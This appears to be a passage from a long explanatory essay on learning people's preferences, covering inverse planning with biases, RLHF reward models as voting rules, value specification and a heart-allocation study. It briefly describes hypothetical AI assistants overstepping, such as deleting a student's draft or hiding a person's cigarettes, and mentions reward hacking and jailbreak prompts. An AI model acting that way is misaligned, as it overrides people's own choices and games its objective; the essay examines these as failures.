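The two sets of results are compatible. The Lunar Lander observer had one number to infer and already knew that the players wanted to land on the pad. If Ben's observer knew that a fit week was worth 10, assuming a discount factor of 0.91 would put the value of a run at −8.1 instead of −8, a trivial error. The observer would still advise running even if it knew only that a fit week was worth between 0 and 100. An imperfect planner is therefore much less dangerous when the observer has reliable limits on what the person might want. Skalse and Abate agree that such limits may avoid some of their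 negative results.

### Modelling known mistakes

Psychologists have described many common mistakes, so an obvious reply is to include them in the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards. Someone who discounts hyperbolically may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but 30 days later take the $100 rather than wait one more day for the $110.

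Their method calculates the probability of many combinations of preferences and biases, given the person's choices. If someone sets out for a vegetarian café and stops at a doughnut shop on the way, the logit rule treats this as evidence that they like doughnuts more. The richer model includes the possibility that they preferred the café and gave in to temptation. Evans and colleagues showed the same kinds of choices to participants, who also attributed them to systematic departures from the best plan. The model's inferences therefore somewhat resemble people's, but people could be wrong about what the café-goer wants.

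*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested the value of such models on simulated people with several kinds of bias. An observer that wrongly assumed people followed the logit rule could reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. Observers often did much better when they knew the type of bias, even without knowing its strength. An observer that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another also did better than one that ignored short-sightedness altogether.

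Some biases made behaviour more informative about preferences than perfectly rational behaviour was. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars no matter how much they cared about speed, so an observer learned almost nothing about that preference. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. That difference gave the observer about half the information needed to identify which of four reward functions the driver had. But the observer needs a precise model of the bias to benefit from this.

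Chan and colleagues say they used simulations because checking an inferred reward against a real person's true reward would require another method of finding the true one, and that method would need its own assumptions about the person's mistakes.

Assuming the wrong bias can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks. The student has underestimated the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. An AI that attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

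Some biases also limit what an observer can learn from behaviour, even if the observer models them correctly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the policy that would be best for them.

Recent work covers more kinds of mistake. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses people's actions to infer biases in what they pay attention to. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) addresses bias when people compare answers from AI systems. Earlier methods gave less weight to everyone's judgments on questions that tend to provoke a bias, including those of people who had avoided it. The 2026 method instead adjusts the assumed rationality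 for each response.

People may also choose badly because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who tries different kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If we assume only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, a recommender can do nearly as well as the person by copying their latest choice. But no method can reliably recover how much they like the other kinds, because a viewer who always picks thrillers may like comedies almost as much or hate them. A viewer who follows the logit rule still picks other kinds occasionally, and picks a kind more often the more they expect to enjoy it. If their estimates of their own enjoyment gradually become accurate, the recommender can recover the whole scale of their preferences from how often they choose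 each kind, provided that it knows the amount of noise and where to set the scale's zero.

### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance by training a neural network to act as the planner. They simulated people moving around a grid in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards. Some of these people were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and some also acted with logit noise.

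The researchers assumed that each simulated person planned the same way in every grid, and tried two ways of excluding absurd pairs of planner and rewards. In the first, they gave the network 7,000 examples with known rewards, so that it could learn the planner before inferring the rewards in another 1,000. In the second, they assumed that people are roughly rational. They trained the network to imitate perfect planners, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the observed behaviour.

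They scored each method by how well someone would do, under the true reward, by planning perfectly for the inferred one:

| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Network trained to assume perfect planning | 67% |
| Network trained to assume the logit rule | 80% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 90% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting from near-rationality | 86% |
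| Planner and rewards learned together, with no starting assumption | 3% |

Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. However, the network's planning was crude, and the resulting errors roughly cancelled the gain from learning. For simulated people who planned perfectly, an exact planning calculation recovered rewards worth 98% of the maximum, compared with 87% for the network that had learned from known rewards. But the exact calculation's score fell to 9% when the simulated people acted with logit noise.

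The network without a starting assumption shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. It was the best method at predicting what people would do when the walls in a grid moved. For perfect planners, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started by assuming near-rationality. But the rewards it inferred were almost useless, so a company that chose between these two methods by their predictions would pick the wrong one.

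All the people in these tests were simulated, and both assumptions are harder to justify for real people. People probably plan differently when they drive than when they shop or look after their health. A person's goal is easy to identify in a chess tournament, but the biases that person shows in chess may not explain why they smoke.

### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning premises about which behaviour counts as a mistake. Behaviour alone can't establish these premises. People infer each other's wants every day and often agree about them. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share such assumptions.

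Some of these assumptions are hardly controversial. In the experiment with boxes of money, for example, Oprea assumed that people prefer more money to less. If we also assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, we can rule out the second row of Ben's table. But we can't tell from either assumption whether Ben smokes because he enjoys it or because he can't stop.

Asking Ben whether he wants to smoke wouldn't settle the question, because his answer is also behaviour. If he says he wishes he didn't smoke, a planner that makes people say what their doctors want to hear would explain that as well as a sincere wish would. Most people would trust Ben's considered wish over his evening habit, at least if he had nothing to gain by lying. That is a reasonable normative assumption, but less so if he had just watched a frightening advertisement.

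Another possibility is to examine how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who holds very strong cards against an opponent who is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter her opponent and judge from his confidence that he will win. If she were a program, her code might show whether she calculated the odds from her cards or from her opponent's manner. Even then, a reader would have to assume that a variable named "cards" represents cards. This is much harder with a brain, which has no labeled variables.

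Armstrong and Mindermann proposed using normative assumptions but illustrated them only with toy examples. Armstrong later used such assumptions in a programme for combining a person's conflicting preferences. Even with the right assumptions, an assistant that correctly concludes that smoking is a mistake by Ben's own standards can increase his reward by hiding his cigarettes, or by taking over any other decision he makes badly. Ben might object to that more than to smoking, but the assistant would take his objection into account only if the reward it had learned included his wish to make his own choices.

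## Learning one utility function from many people's ratings

AI companies fit something like a utility function to people's preferences when they train chatbots. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a neural network learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. The scores summarise the raters' preferences reasonably well if the raters broadly agree. When they disagree, the network still ranks all the answers in a single order, which may not be the one that would serve the raters best on average.

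### From comparisons to scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers from a language model to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a network that takes a question and an answer and returns a score r. With the noise set to 1, the logit rule, which this field calls the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other.

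Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the usual loss for a single comparison:

loss = log(1 + e^(−[r(preferred) − r(rejected)]))

The loss is close to zero when the preferred answer scores much higher, and it grows when the scores are the wrong way round. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over all the comparisons. Suppose that 75 out of 100 raters prefer A to B:

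| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted share preferring A | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.562 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.627 |

If the scores start out equal, training widens the gap to 1.1, where the prediction matches the raters' 75–25 split. A wider gap would fit the 75 raters better but the other 25 much worse. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the prediction, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons and how it affects the final system, not by reading its scores as absolute utilities.

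Developers then train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(kr), where r is the answer's score and k is larger when the penalty is weaker, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three quarters of the raters preferred answer A to answer B, and the model originally gave both equally often. With k = 1, the trained model gives A 75% of the time, matching the raters' split. With k = 5, it gives A 243 times as often as B.

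Reward models are still usually trained on comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry form as dominant in current practice. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls preference data the "engine" of this kind of training, because nobody can write a precise formula for what people want from an answer.

Some newer systems score each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion, much like the formula for Ben's jobs. A rubric is easier to inspect, but it still produces one number, and human comparisons may still shape it. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), for example, trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and rewards both for reproducing people's choices between pairs of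 answers. Developers can also get comparisons from other AI systems.

### A majority with a weak preference

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users have well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students with low incomes. Suppose that answer A leaves the grant out and answer B mentions it, with these utilities:

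| Raters | Share | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 60% | 6 | 5 |
| Lower income | 40% | 1 | 9 |
| Average | | 4.0 | 6.6 |

If all the raters pick the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets a score 0.4 higher than B's, even though B's average utility is much higher. If the model originally gave both answers equally often, training with k = 10 would make it mention the grant less than 2% of the time.

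Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because people would make the same choices if the 60% cared a great deal and the 40% hardly at all. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method of learning from such comparisons can always rank answers by average utility, even with unlimited data.

Average utility may not be the right target. Calculating it requires comparing utilities between people, and their preferences don't provide a way to do that. It also gives more influence to people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous. In the Pell Grant case, though, most people would agree that being able to afford college matters more than not having to read a few irrelevant lines.

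Training does rank answers by average utility if raters' differences from the average are random noise with the same distribution for every answer. That may be roughly true when raters differ only because they are tired or rushed. It is false here because the lower-income students' strong preference is about one particular piece of information.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call a student's income "hidden context", something that affects the ratings but isn't in the reward model's input. A chatbot that knew a student's income could mention the grant only if the student might need it. Giving the chatbot this information works well for personal advice, but it doesn't help with a rule that has to be the same for everyone.

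### Training as an election

With only two answers, this training amounts to a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with more answers, it ranks them by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another answer picked at random.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for the ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer. Suppose the reward model predicts that answer A wins 55% of its comparisons on average, but A really wins 60%. Raising A's score slightly would then reduce the loss. When no adjustment can reduce the loss, every answer's predicted average win rate must equal its real one. Answers with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so the scores rank the answers by Borda count.

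Now suppose the developers add answer C, a clumsier version of B that everyone likes slightly less than B. The higher-income raters rank the answers A, B, C, and the lower-income raters rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

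B now scores higher than A, although nobody has changed their mind about either. The reward model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can fail to select an option that beats every other one head to head. Here the change happens to raise average utility, but a clumsier version of A would have increased A's lead instead.

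Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the number of copies in the training data can affect the ranking. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, which requires choosing how to measure similarity.

Developers can also change the voting rule without meaning to. Before training, many record only the majority's choice for each pair of answers and treat the minority's choices as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins two contests and B wins one, so A comes first again.

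Raters who understand the Borda count can exploit it. If the higher-income raters pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and A would finish first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Real reward models calculate all their scores from shared parameters instead of storing a separate score for each answer. This lets them score answers that nobody has rated, but it also means that adjusting one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model which adds up fixed features of each answer can rank answer B above answer A even when every rater prefers A. This can happen when ranking that pair correctly would make the model fit many other comparisons worse.

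### How much comparisons can lose

The raters in these examples never made mistakes, but mistakes can help, because people make more of them when they care less about the choice. If the raters in the Pell Grant case follow the logit rule with a noise of 1, the higher-income ones pick A over B 73% of the time, while the others almost always pick B. A then wins 44% of the comparisons, and training favours B.

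But the logit curve flattens, so a very strong preference produces almost the same choices as a fairly strong one. If the higher-income raters valued A at 8 instead of 6, raters would choose A in 57% of the comparisons, although B would still have the higher average utility, at 6.6 against 5.2.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much utility can be lost this way. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that every rater follows the logit rule, with a parameter η that measures how reliably raters choose. At η = 5, a rater picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

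If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below η/2. At η = 5 that is about 2.5, so some populations would get only 40% of the average utility they could have had. RLHF's distortion is at least about η when η is large. When the language model must stay close to its original behaviour, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η, and it can be unbounded if the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently. These are worst cases, so they don't measure how much utility a typical chatbot loses. They also assume that a utility of 0.5 is worth the same for one person as for another.

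Asking each rater more than one question can provide the missing information. Suppose half the raters pick A. They may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B. If everyone answered twice, the indifferent raters would contradict themselves about half the time and the others almost never. Halpern and colleagues review results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population. The time people take to choose may also indicate how much they care. But RLHF pools the answers without tracking who gave them. Gölz and colleagues prove that the η/2 limit still applies to RLHF however many comparisons each rater makes.

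### Doing without a single score

Suppose that a third of the raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Each rater has a consistent order, but two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No set of scores can represent all three majority preferences. Bradley–Terry training gives the three answers the same score and predicts that raters will split evenly on every pair.

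Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model without scores. The model learns to give answers that raters prefer as often as possible to those of its strongest rival, usually by competing against versions of itself. In this case, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time, since a rival could beat any other mixture. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has a distortion of about η/2 for large η, even when the model has to stay close to its original behaviour. No method can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per rater.

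A method with a better worst case can still give a worse result in some cases. In the version of the Pell Grant example with three answers and no mistakes, A beats both B and C, so Nash learning would always give A. The Borda count selects B, which has a higher average utility than A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train the reward model to give each answer a range of possible scores. They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic, in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into saying something harmful. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time when trained on the helpfulness ratings, 4% when trained on the harmlessness ratings, and 25% when trained on both. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range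 reduced that 25% to 13% in their best version. Accuracy in predicting which answers raters found more helpful fell only from 68% to 66%.

This method detects disagreement well, but it learns from the same kind of comparisons, so it can't reliably recover how strongly each side feels. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns a separate reward for each of several values and a different set of weights for each agent. It has been tried only in simulations of firefighting and route choice. It would suit an assistant that serves one person at a time, but a system acting for everyone would still need a rule for combining their weights.

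### Asking a language model what people value

Language models learn a great deal about human judgements from text before anyone trains them on ratings. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that this undercuts the claim that values are hard to specify. He was responding to Yudkowsky and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. One of Yudkowsky's stories illustrates the difficulty. Someone wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, but the wish leaves out everything else they want for her, and a genie throws her out of the building.

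Barnett accused MIRI of having called it hard both to produce a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can and to make a machine pursue that function. Barnett did not accuse MIRI of expecting advanced AI to misunderstand people. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use its replies as the function. The problem of making a machine pursue the function would remain unsolved.

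Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was shaping what it wanted, and that the complexity of human values made this harder because there was more to get right. One reader suggested, on Barnett's behalf, that a program can now include a very short instruction to ask GPT what is good. Another commenter objected that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks it would make a powerful AI safe. Others thought this comparison was unfair, because a stranger on the phone would be slow and know little about the decision, while a language model can be part of the system that makes it.

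Some evidence supports Barnett's account of the history. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task", so MIRI regarded specification as an open problem. But MIRI wrote in its 2017 research agenda that machines could learn values from data, as they learn to recognise cats, so it had not claimed that learning would fail.

Current models strengthen Barnett's case about specification. They are far more capable than GPT-4, and nobody needs to tell them that the mother should be alive and unhurt. Researchers also now use language models' judgements directly as training targets. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), one model writes criteria for good answers to 2,000 questions, another scores answers against them, and a third trains on the scores.

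But Barnett defined the problem as finding a function that a machine could safely optimise, which requires more than sensible answers to ordinary questions. Training favours whatever answers score highly, including those the judge overrates by mistake. *CDRRM* (2026) describes opaque reward models as prone to this "reward hacking", and the survey of rubric methods warns that an optimiser can exploit a badly chosen rubric too.

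Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing and wanting still matters, because a chatbot may recognise that an answer is harmful and give it anyway when someone finds the right prompt. One commenter on Barnett's post said that models which resisted jailbreaks without extra filters would be a reason for more optimism. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that knowing what honesty means doesn't make a system honest, but that such concepts are more likely to shape models' motives because models learn them early in their development. That seems plausible, though only evidence about how models behave can show how strong the effect is.

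Barnett's standard is the judgement of an average person, which is clear enough when almost everyone agrees, as they do about the mother in the burning building. But people disagree about whether the chatbot should mention the Pell Grant, so a model that gives everyone the same answer will match only some people's judgement. If its developers trained it on pooled comparisons, the answer it gives may depend on whether those comparisons happened to include a clumsily worded copy of one of the answers.

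## Utility functions learned for allocating donor organs

More than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for an organ transplant, and there are far too few donors. American policy for allocating hearts sorts patients into 68 tiers by medical urgency, blood type and distance from the donor, then ranks patients within each tier by waiting time. Experts wrote these rules by hand. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) tried to start from people's values instead. They asked people what a transplant system should achieve, fitted a utility function to the answers, and trained a program to use that function to allocate hearts in a simulation.

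### Six outcomes in one question

Respondents compared pairs of imaginary transplant systems, each described by six outcomes. The table shows one such pair, with the average weight that the study later found for each outcome:

| Outcome | System A | System B | Range | Mean weight | Effect on B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 9.7 | 10.4 | 5–22 | 0.37 | +0.015 |
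| One-year survival without a transplant | 53.5% | 67.4% | 50–100% | 0.28 | +0.078 |
| Patients who get a heart within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% | 40–100% | 0.12 | −0.004 |
| Transplant rate, patients from poor areas | 62.6% | 57.2% | 20–80% | 0.09 | −0.008 |
| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 26.0% | 26.8% | 20–80% | 0.10 | +0.001 |
| Miles a heart travels | 854 | 805 | 0–1,000 | 0.04 | +0.002 |

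Patients are hard to match if they have blood type O or an immune system that would react against many donors. The formula is the additive one that scored Ben's jobs, with a linear score for each outcome. For example, System B's advantage in survival is 0.278 of the range, which adds 0.278 × 0.28 = 0.078 to its lead. In total B leads by 0.084, so someone with the mean weights should choose it. Respondents could also answer that a pair was too close to call.

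The weights depend on the ranges, so they are easier to understand as trade-offs. One more year of life per donor heart counts for about as much as four more percentage points of survival on the waiting list.

### Why the formula is linear

Zilberstein and colleagues prove that finding the best outcome for just two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. This result applies when people never prefer less of a good outcome to more, but their utilities can otherwise take any form.

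In the proof, the squares of an outcome's scores must add up to 1, so a higher score on one objective means a lower score on another. Some outcomes have equal scores on half of the objectives and zero on the rest. With six objectives, there are 20 of these even splits. Ann has a private list of the splits she accepts. An outcome has a utility of 1 for her if it does at least as well on every objective as one of the splits on her list, and a utility of 0 otherwise. Because no possible outcome can beat a split on one objective without doing worse on another, only the splits on her list satisfy Ann, and learning that she accepts one of them reveals nothing about whether she accepts the others.

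Ben also has a list. If some split is on both lists, the best outcome has a total utility of 2; otherwise, no outcome has a total above 1. So anyone who can find the best outcome can tell whether the lists overlap. Computer scientists have long known that checking for overlap takes a number of bits proportional to the number of possible splits, even if the answer may be wrong a third of the time. With 20 objectives, there are 184,756 even splits, but a question with three possible answers supplies at most 1.6 bits.

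This is a good reason to assume that the utility function has some structure, but it only weakly supports making the function linear. The proof uses all-or-nothing utilities that hardly anyone has, and with six objectives it involves only 20 splits. It doesn't rule out a formula with a separate curve for each objective, which could represent someone who cares more about raising survival from 50% to 60% than from 90% to 100%. Zilberstein and colleagues chose the linear form because it is common, easy to interpret and possible to learn from a modest number of questions.

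### Narrowing down the weights

Each question depends on the respondent's earlier answers. If only two outcomes mattered, the first question could compare two systems that Ann would rate equally if she gave both outcomes the same weight. If she preferred the system with more years of life, her answer would rule out every weight below one half for years of life, and the next question could test the middle of the remaining range. With six outcomes, the possible weights form a five-dimensional region. The program finds a central point in this region and presents two systems that would tie at that point, so either answer rules out a large part of the region.

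This usually works quickly, but it can stall before the region is small enough, so after 30 questions the program switches to a slower method with a guarantee. The slower method relies on the fact that, among outcomes whose squared scores add up to 1, a person's favourite has scores in the same proportions as their weights. For example, someone with weights in the ratio 3 to 4 likes scores of 0.6 and 0.8 best. To find the weights, the program therefore looks for the respondent's favourite among millions of candidates. It draws a small sample, has the respondent rank it by comparing pairs, and discards every candidate that the ranking rules out as the favourite. It then repeats this with the rest. If people answer without error, the expected number of questions grows roughly with the square of the number of objectives instead of exponentially.

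In simulations with six objectives, the combined method needed about as many questions as the best existing algorithm, and its error was 30% lower when the answers were noisy. Real respondents needed 39.8 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74.

### Who answered, and how well the formula fits

Twenty-six people finished, and each then answered ten more randomly chosen questions so that the researchers could compare the answers with the formula's predictions. The predictions matched 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% when questions that respondents called too close are excluded. Agreement rises to 91.2% with a tolerance of 0.1, but that test is generous. System B leads by only 0.084 in the table, so a respondent with the mean weights who chose System A would still count as agreeing with the formula.

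The researchers also tested three language models against the linear formula. Thirteen respondents had explained some of their choices in writing, and the models predicted their answers from these explanations and their earlier choices. The best model was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the formula. When the researchers also gave the models the formula's weights and its prediction for each question, the best reached 79.2%, four fewer correct answers out of 130 than the formula alone. The test included no formulas with curves or thresholds, so it gives only limited support to the linear form.

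Another 22 people quit the survey after an average of 8.3 questions, and the researchers excluded them. If some quit because they found the trade-offs impossible or objectionable, the mean weights don't reflect that view. All 26 respondents came from academic communities, and 14 had doctorates. The published demographics don't show whether any of them was waiting for a heart or worked in transplantation.

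The respondents also disagreed a good deal. The weight on patients who are hard to match averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few people must have cared about it far more than the rest. Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the weights, which maximises the respondents' total utility if a unit of utility counts equally for everyone. They note that other ways of combining the weights are possible.

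### What the scores of 0.66 and 0.95 measure

The researchers calculated the best possible allocation of hearts for January to March 2019, given full knowledge of which donors and patients would appear. They then trained a neural network to imitate those decisions without the foresight, and tested it on records from April to December:

| Outcome | Current policy | Most life years first | Optimised policy | Perfect foresight |
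|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Patients who get a heart within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, poor areas | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles a heart travels | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
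| Learned utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best possible utility | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The last row uses the learned utility function itself. The 0.95 therefore measures how well the program followed the respondents' average weights, and it would be just as high if those weights were badly wrong. The current policy scores 0.66 partly because nobody designed it to maximise this function.

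The ratios also depend on the scale's arbitrary zero. Adding 0.5 to every score would leave the respondents' preferences unchanged but change the ratios from 0.66 and 0.95 to 0.84 and 0.97. Comparing differences avoids this problem. By that measure, the optimised policy closes 84% of the gap between the current policy and perfect foresight.

About nine tenths of that improvement comes from the extra years of life. A policy that gives each heart to the patient with the most years to gain closes 77% of the gap without asking anyone about their values. Waiting-list survival had the second-largest weight, but it hardly differs between the policies, so how much respondents valued it made almost no difference. The simulation estimates years gained with a statistical model, so a policy that relies on these estimates will look better than it is wherever the model overestimates the benefit of a match.

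Still, the case for the optimised policy doesn't require precise weights. It beats the current policy on every outcome except distance, so anyone who prefers the current one must care a great deal about how far hearts travel. The choice between the optimised policy and the one that puts life years first depends more on values. But someone who cared only about years of life and patients from poor areas would put life years first only if they gave years of life about 14 times as much weight as helping patients from poor areas. An error of a few hundredths in the weights therefore matters little when comparing these policies, though it would matter more if the formula had to choose between two patients.

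### Asking the same people again

The heart study tested its formula right after the main questions, so it couldn't show whether people would give the same answers a few days later. Two studies examined this by repeatedly asking members of the public to choose between imaginary kidney patients.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In one case, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had been waiting for 5 years, was underweight and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain 20 years, had been waiting for 3, was obese and had no dependents, but would be able to work twice as many hours. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases were repeated in every session, with the patients and their details in a different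 order.

The researchers analysed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which used more complicated cases. People gave their usual answer about 99% of the time when one patient was clearly favoured, but 82–90% of the time on controversial cases. Only 5 of the 52 were consistent on all six cases.

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks in at least three of the five sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts about the patients favoured the same patient.

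These percentages can make people look more consistent than they are. If someone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, any two of their answers to the same question will differ about 24% of the time. Someone who answered ten times by tossing a coin would score about 38% on average, not 50%, because whichever patient came up more often would count as their usual answer.

Both studies also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. The gap is small, but 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. When the researchers used a fixed rule to answer the same questions without errors, models fitted to different sessions still agreed only 88.6%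 of the time. More than half of the disagreement between a person's models would therefore appear even if that person followed the same rule every time.

Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that people change how they decide, but occasional slips would also produce it. The larger study, by Keswani and colleagues, has better evidence of change. Two models of the same person agreed less when more time had passed between the sessions, which slips alone wouldn't explain. The correlation between elapsed time and agreement was only −0.12, so most people's models can't have drifted far in two weeks. People had also had more practice by the later sessions, and this may have caused the drift instead of the passage of time.

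### Noise or a change of mind

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain most of the changes. In the smaller study, participants were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to correct fewer than 2% of them. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. They changed their answers most often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. Some may have been indifferent between the two, in which case their answers could vary even if their values didn't. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice would still matter to the patients.

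In the larger study, Keswani and colleagues divided participants by whether their answers and their fitted models were steadier than the median. The 147 who were steady on both counts relied increasingly on the fact they considered most important. Another 55 kept roughly the same model but answered repeated cases inconsistently. The 153 who were unsteady on both counts kept changing how much weight they gave to each fact. A neural network trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steadiest one, and its errors became more common over time in three of four tests.

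If people relied on fewer facts in later sessions because they were tired, a system that acts for them should use their earlier answers, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should use the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right and that researchers should also ask people for their reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about mistakes leads to the same conclusion, since treating a change as noise is a normative assumption.

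The timing of a changed answer helps somewhat in judging whether the person's values changed. Most of the repeated cases came up twice in a session, and in the larger study a session lasted about 22 minutes. Someone who switches back and forth in that time has probably not revised their values twice, but someone who switches once and gives the new answer in every later session may well have revised them. The headline figures combine the two patterns. Averaging a person's answers over several sessions is sensible for the first pattern, but for the second it would mix a view the person has given up with the one they now hold.

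### Thresholds and shortcuts

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public about similar kidney cases. While explaining their reasons, four changed their minds about whether a fact was relevant. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, but then treated them as a sign of quality of life. These shifts look more like changes in moral view than noise, although being asked for reasons may have prompted them.

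Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other nonlinear rules to weigh facts about patients. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Suppose having dependents is worth 2 points to someone, whether there are one or two. A linear formula might give 1 point for each, which would undervalue the first dependent and wrongly favor patients with two over patients with one. Other participants counted waiting time only once it reached 5 to 10 years. The interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live that long on average, so this threshold probably came from the briefing.

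A separate curve for each fact could represent these thresholds, but some of the shortcuts are harder to accommodate. Several people gave a fact more or less weight depending on the others, for example by counting children only if the patient was young. One compared years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose that a difference of less than five years counts as close, and consider three patients:

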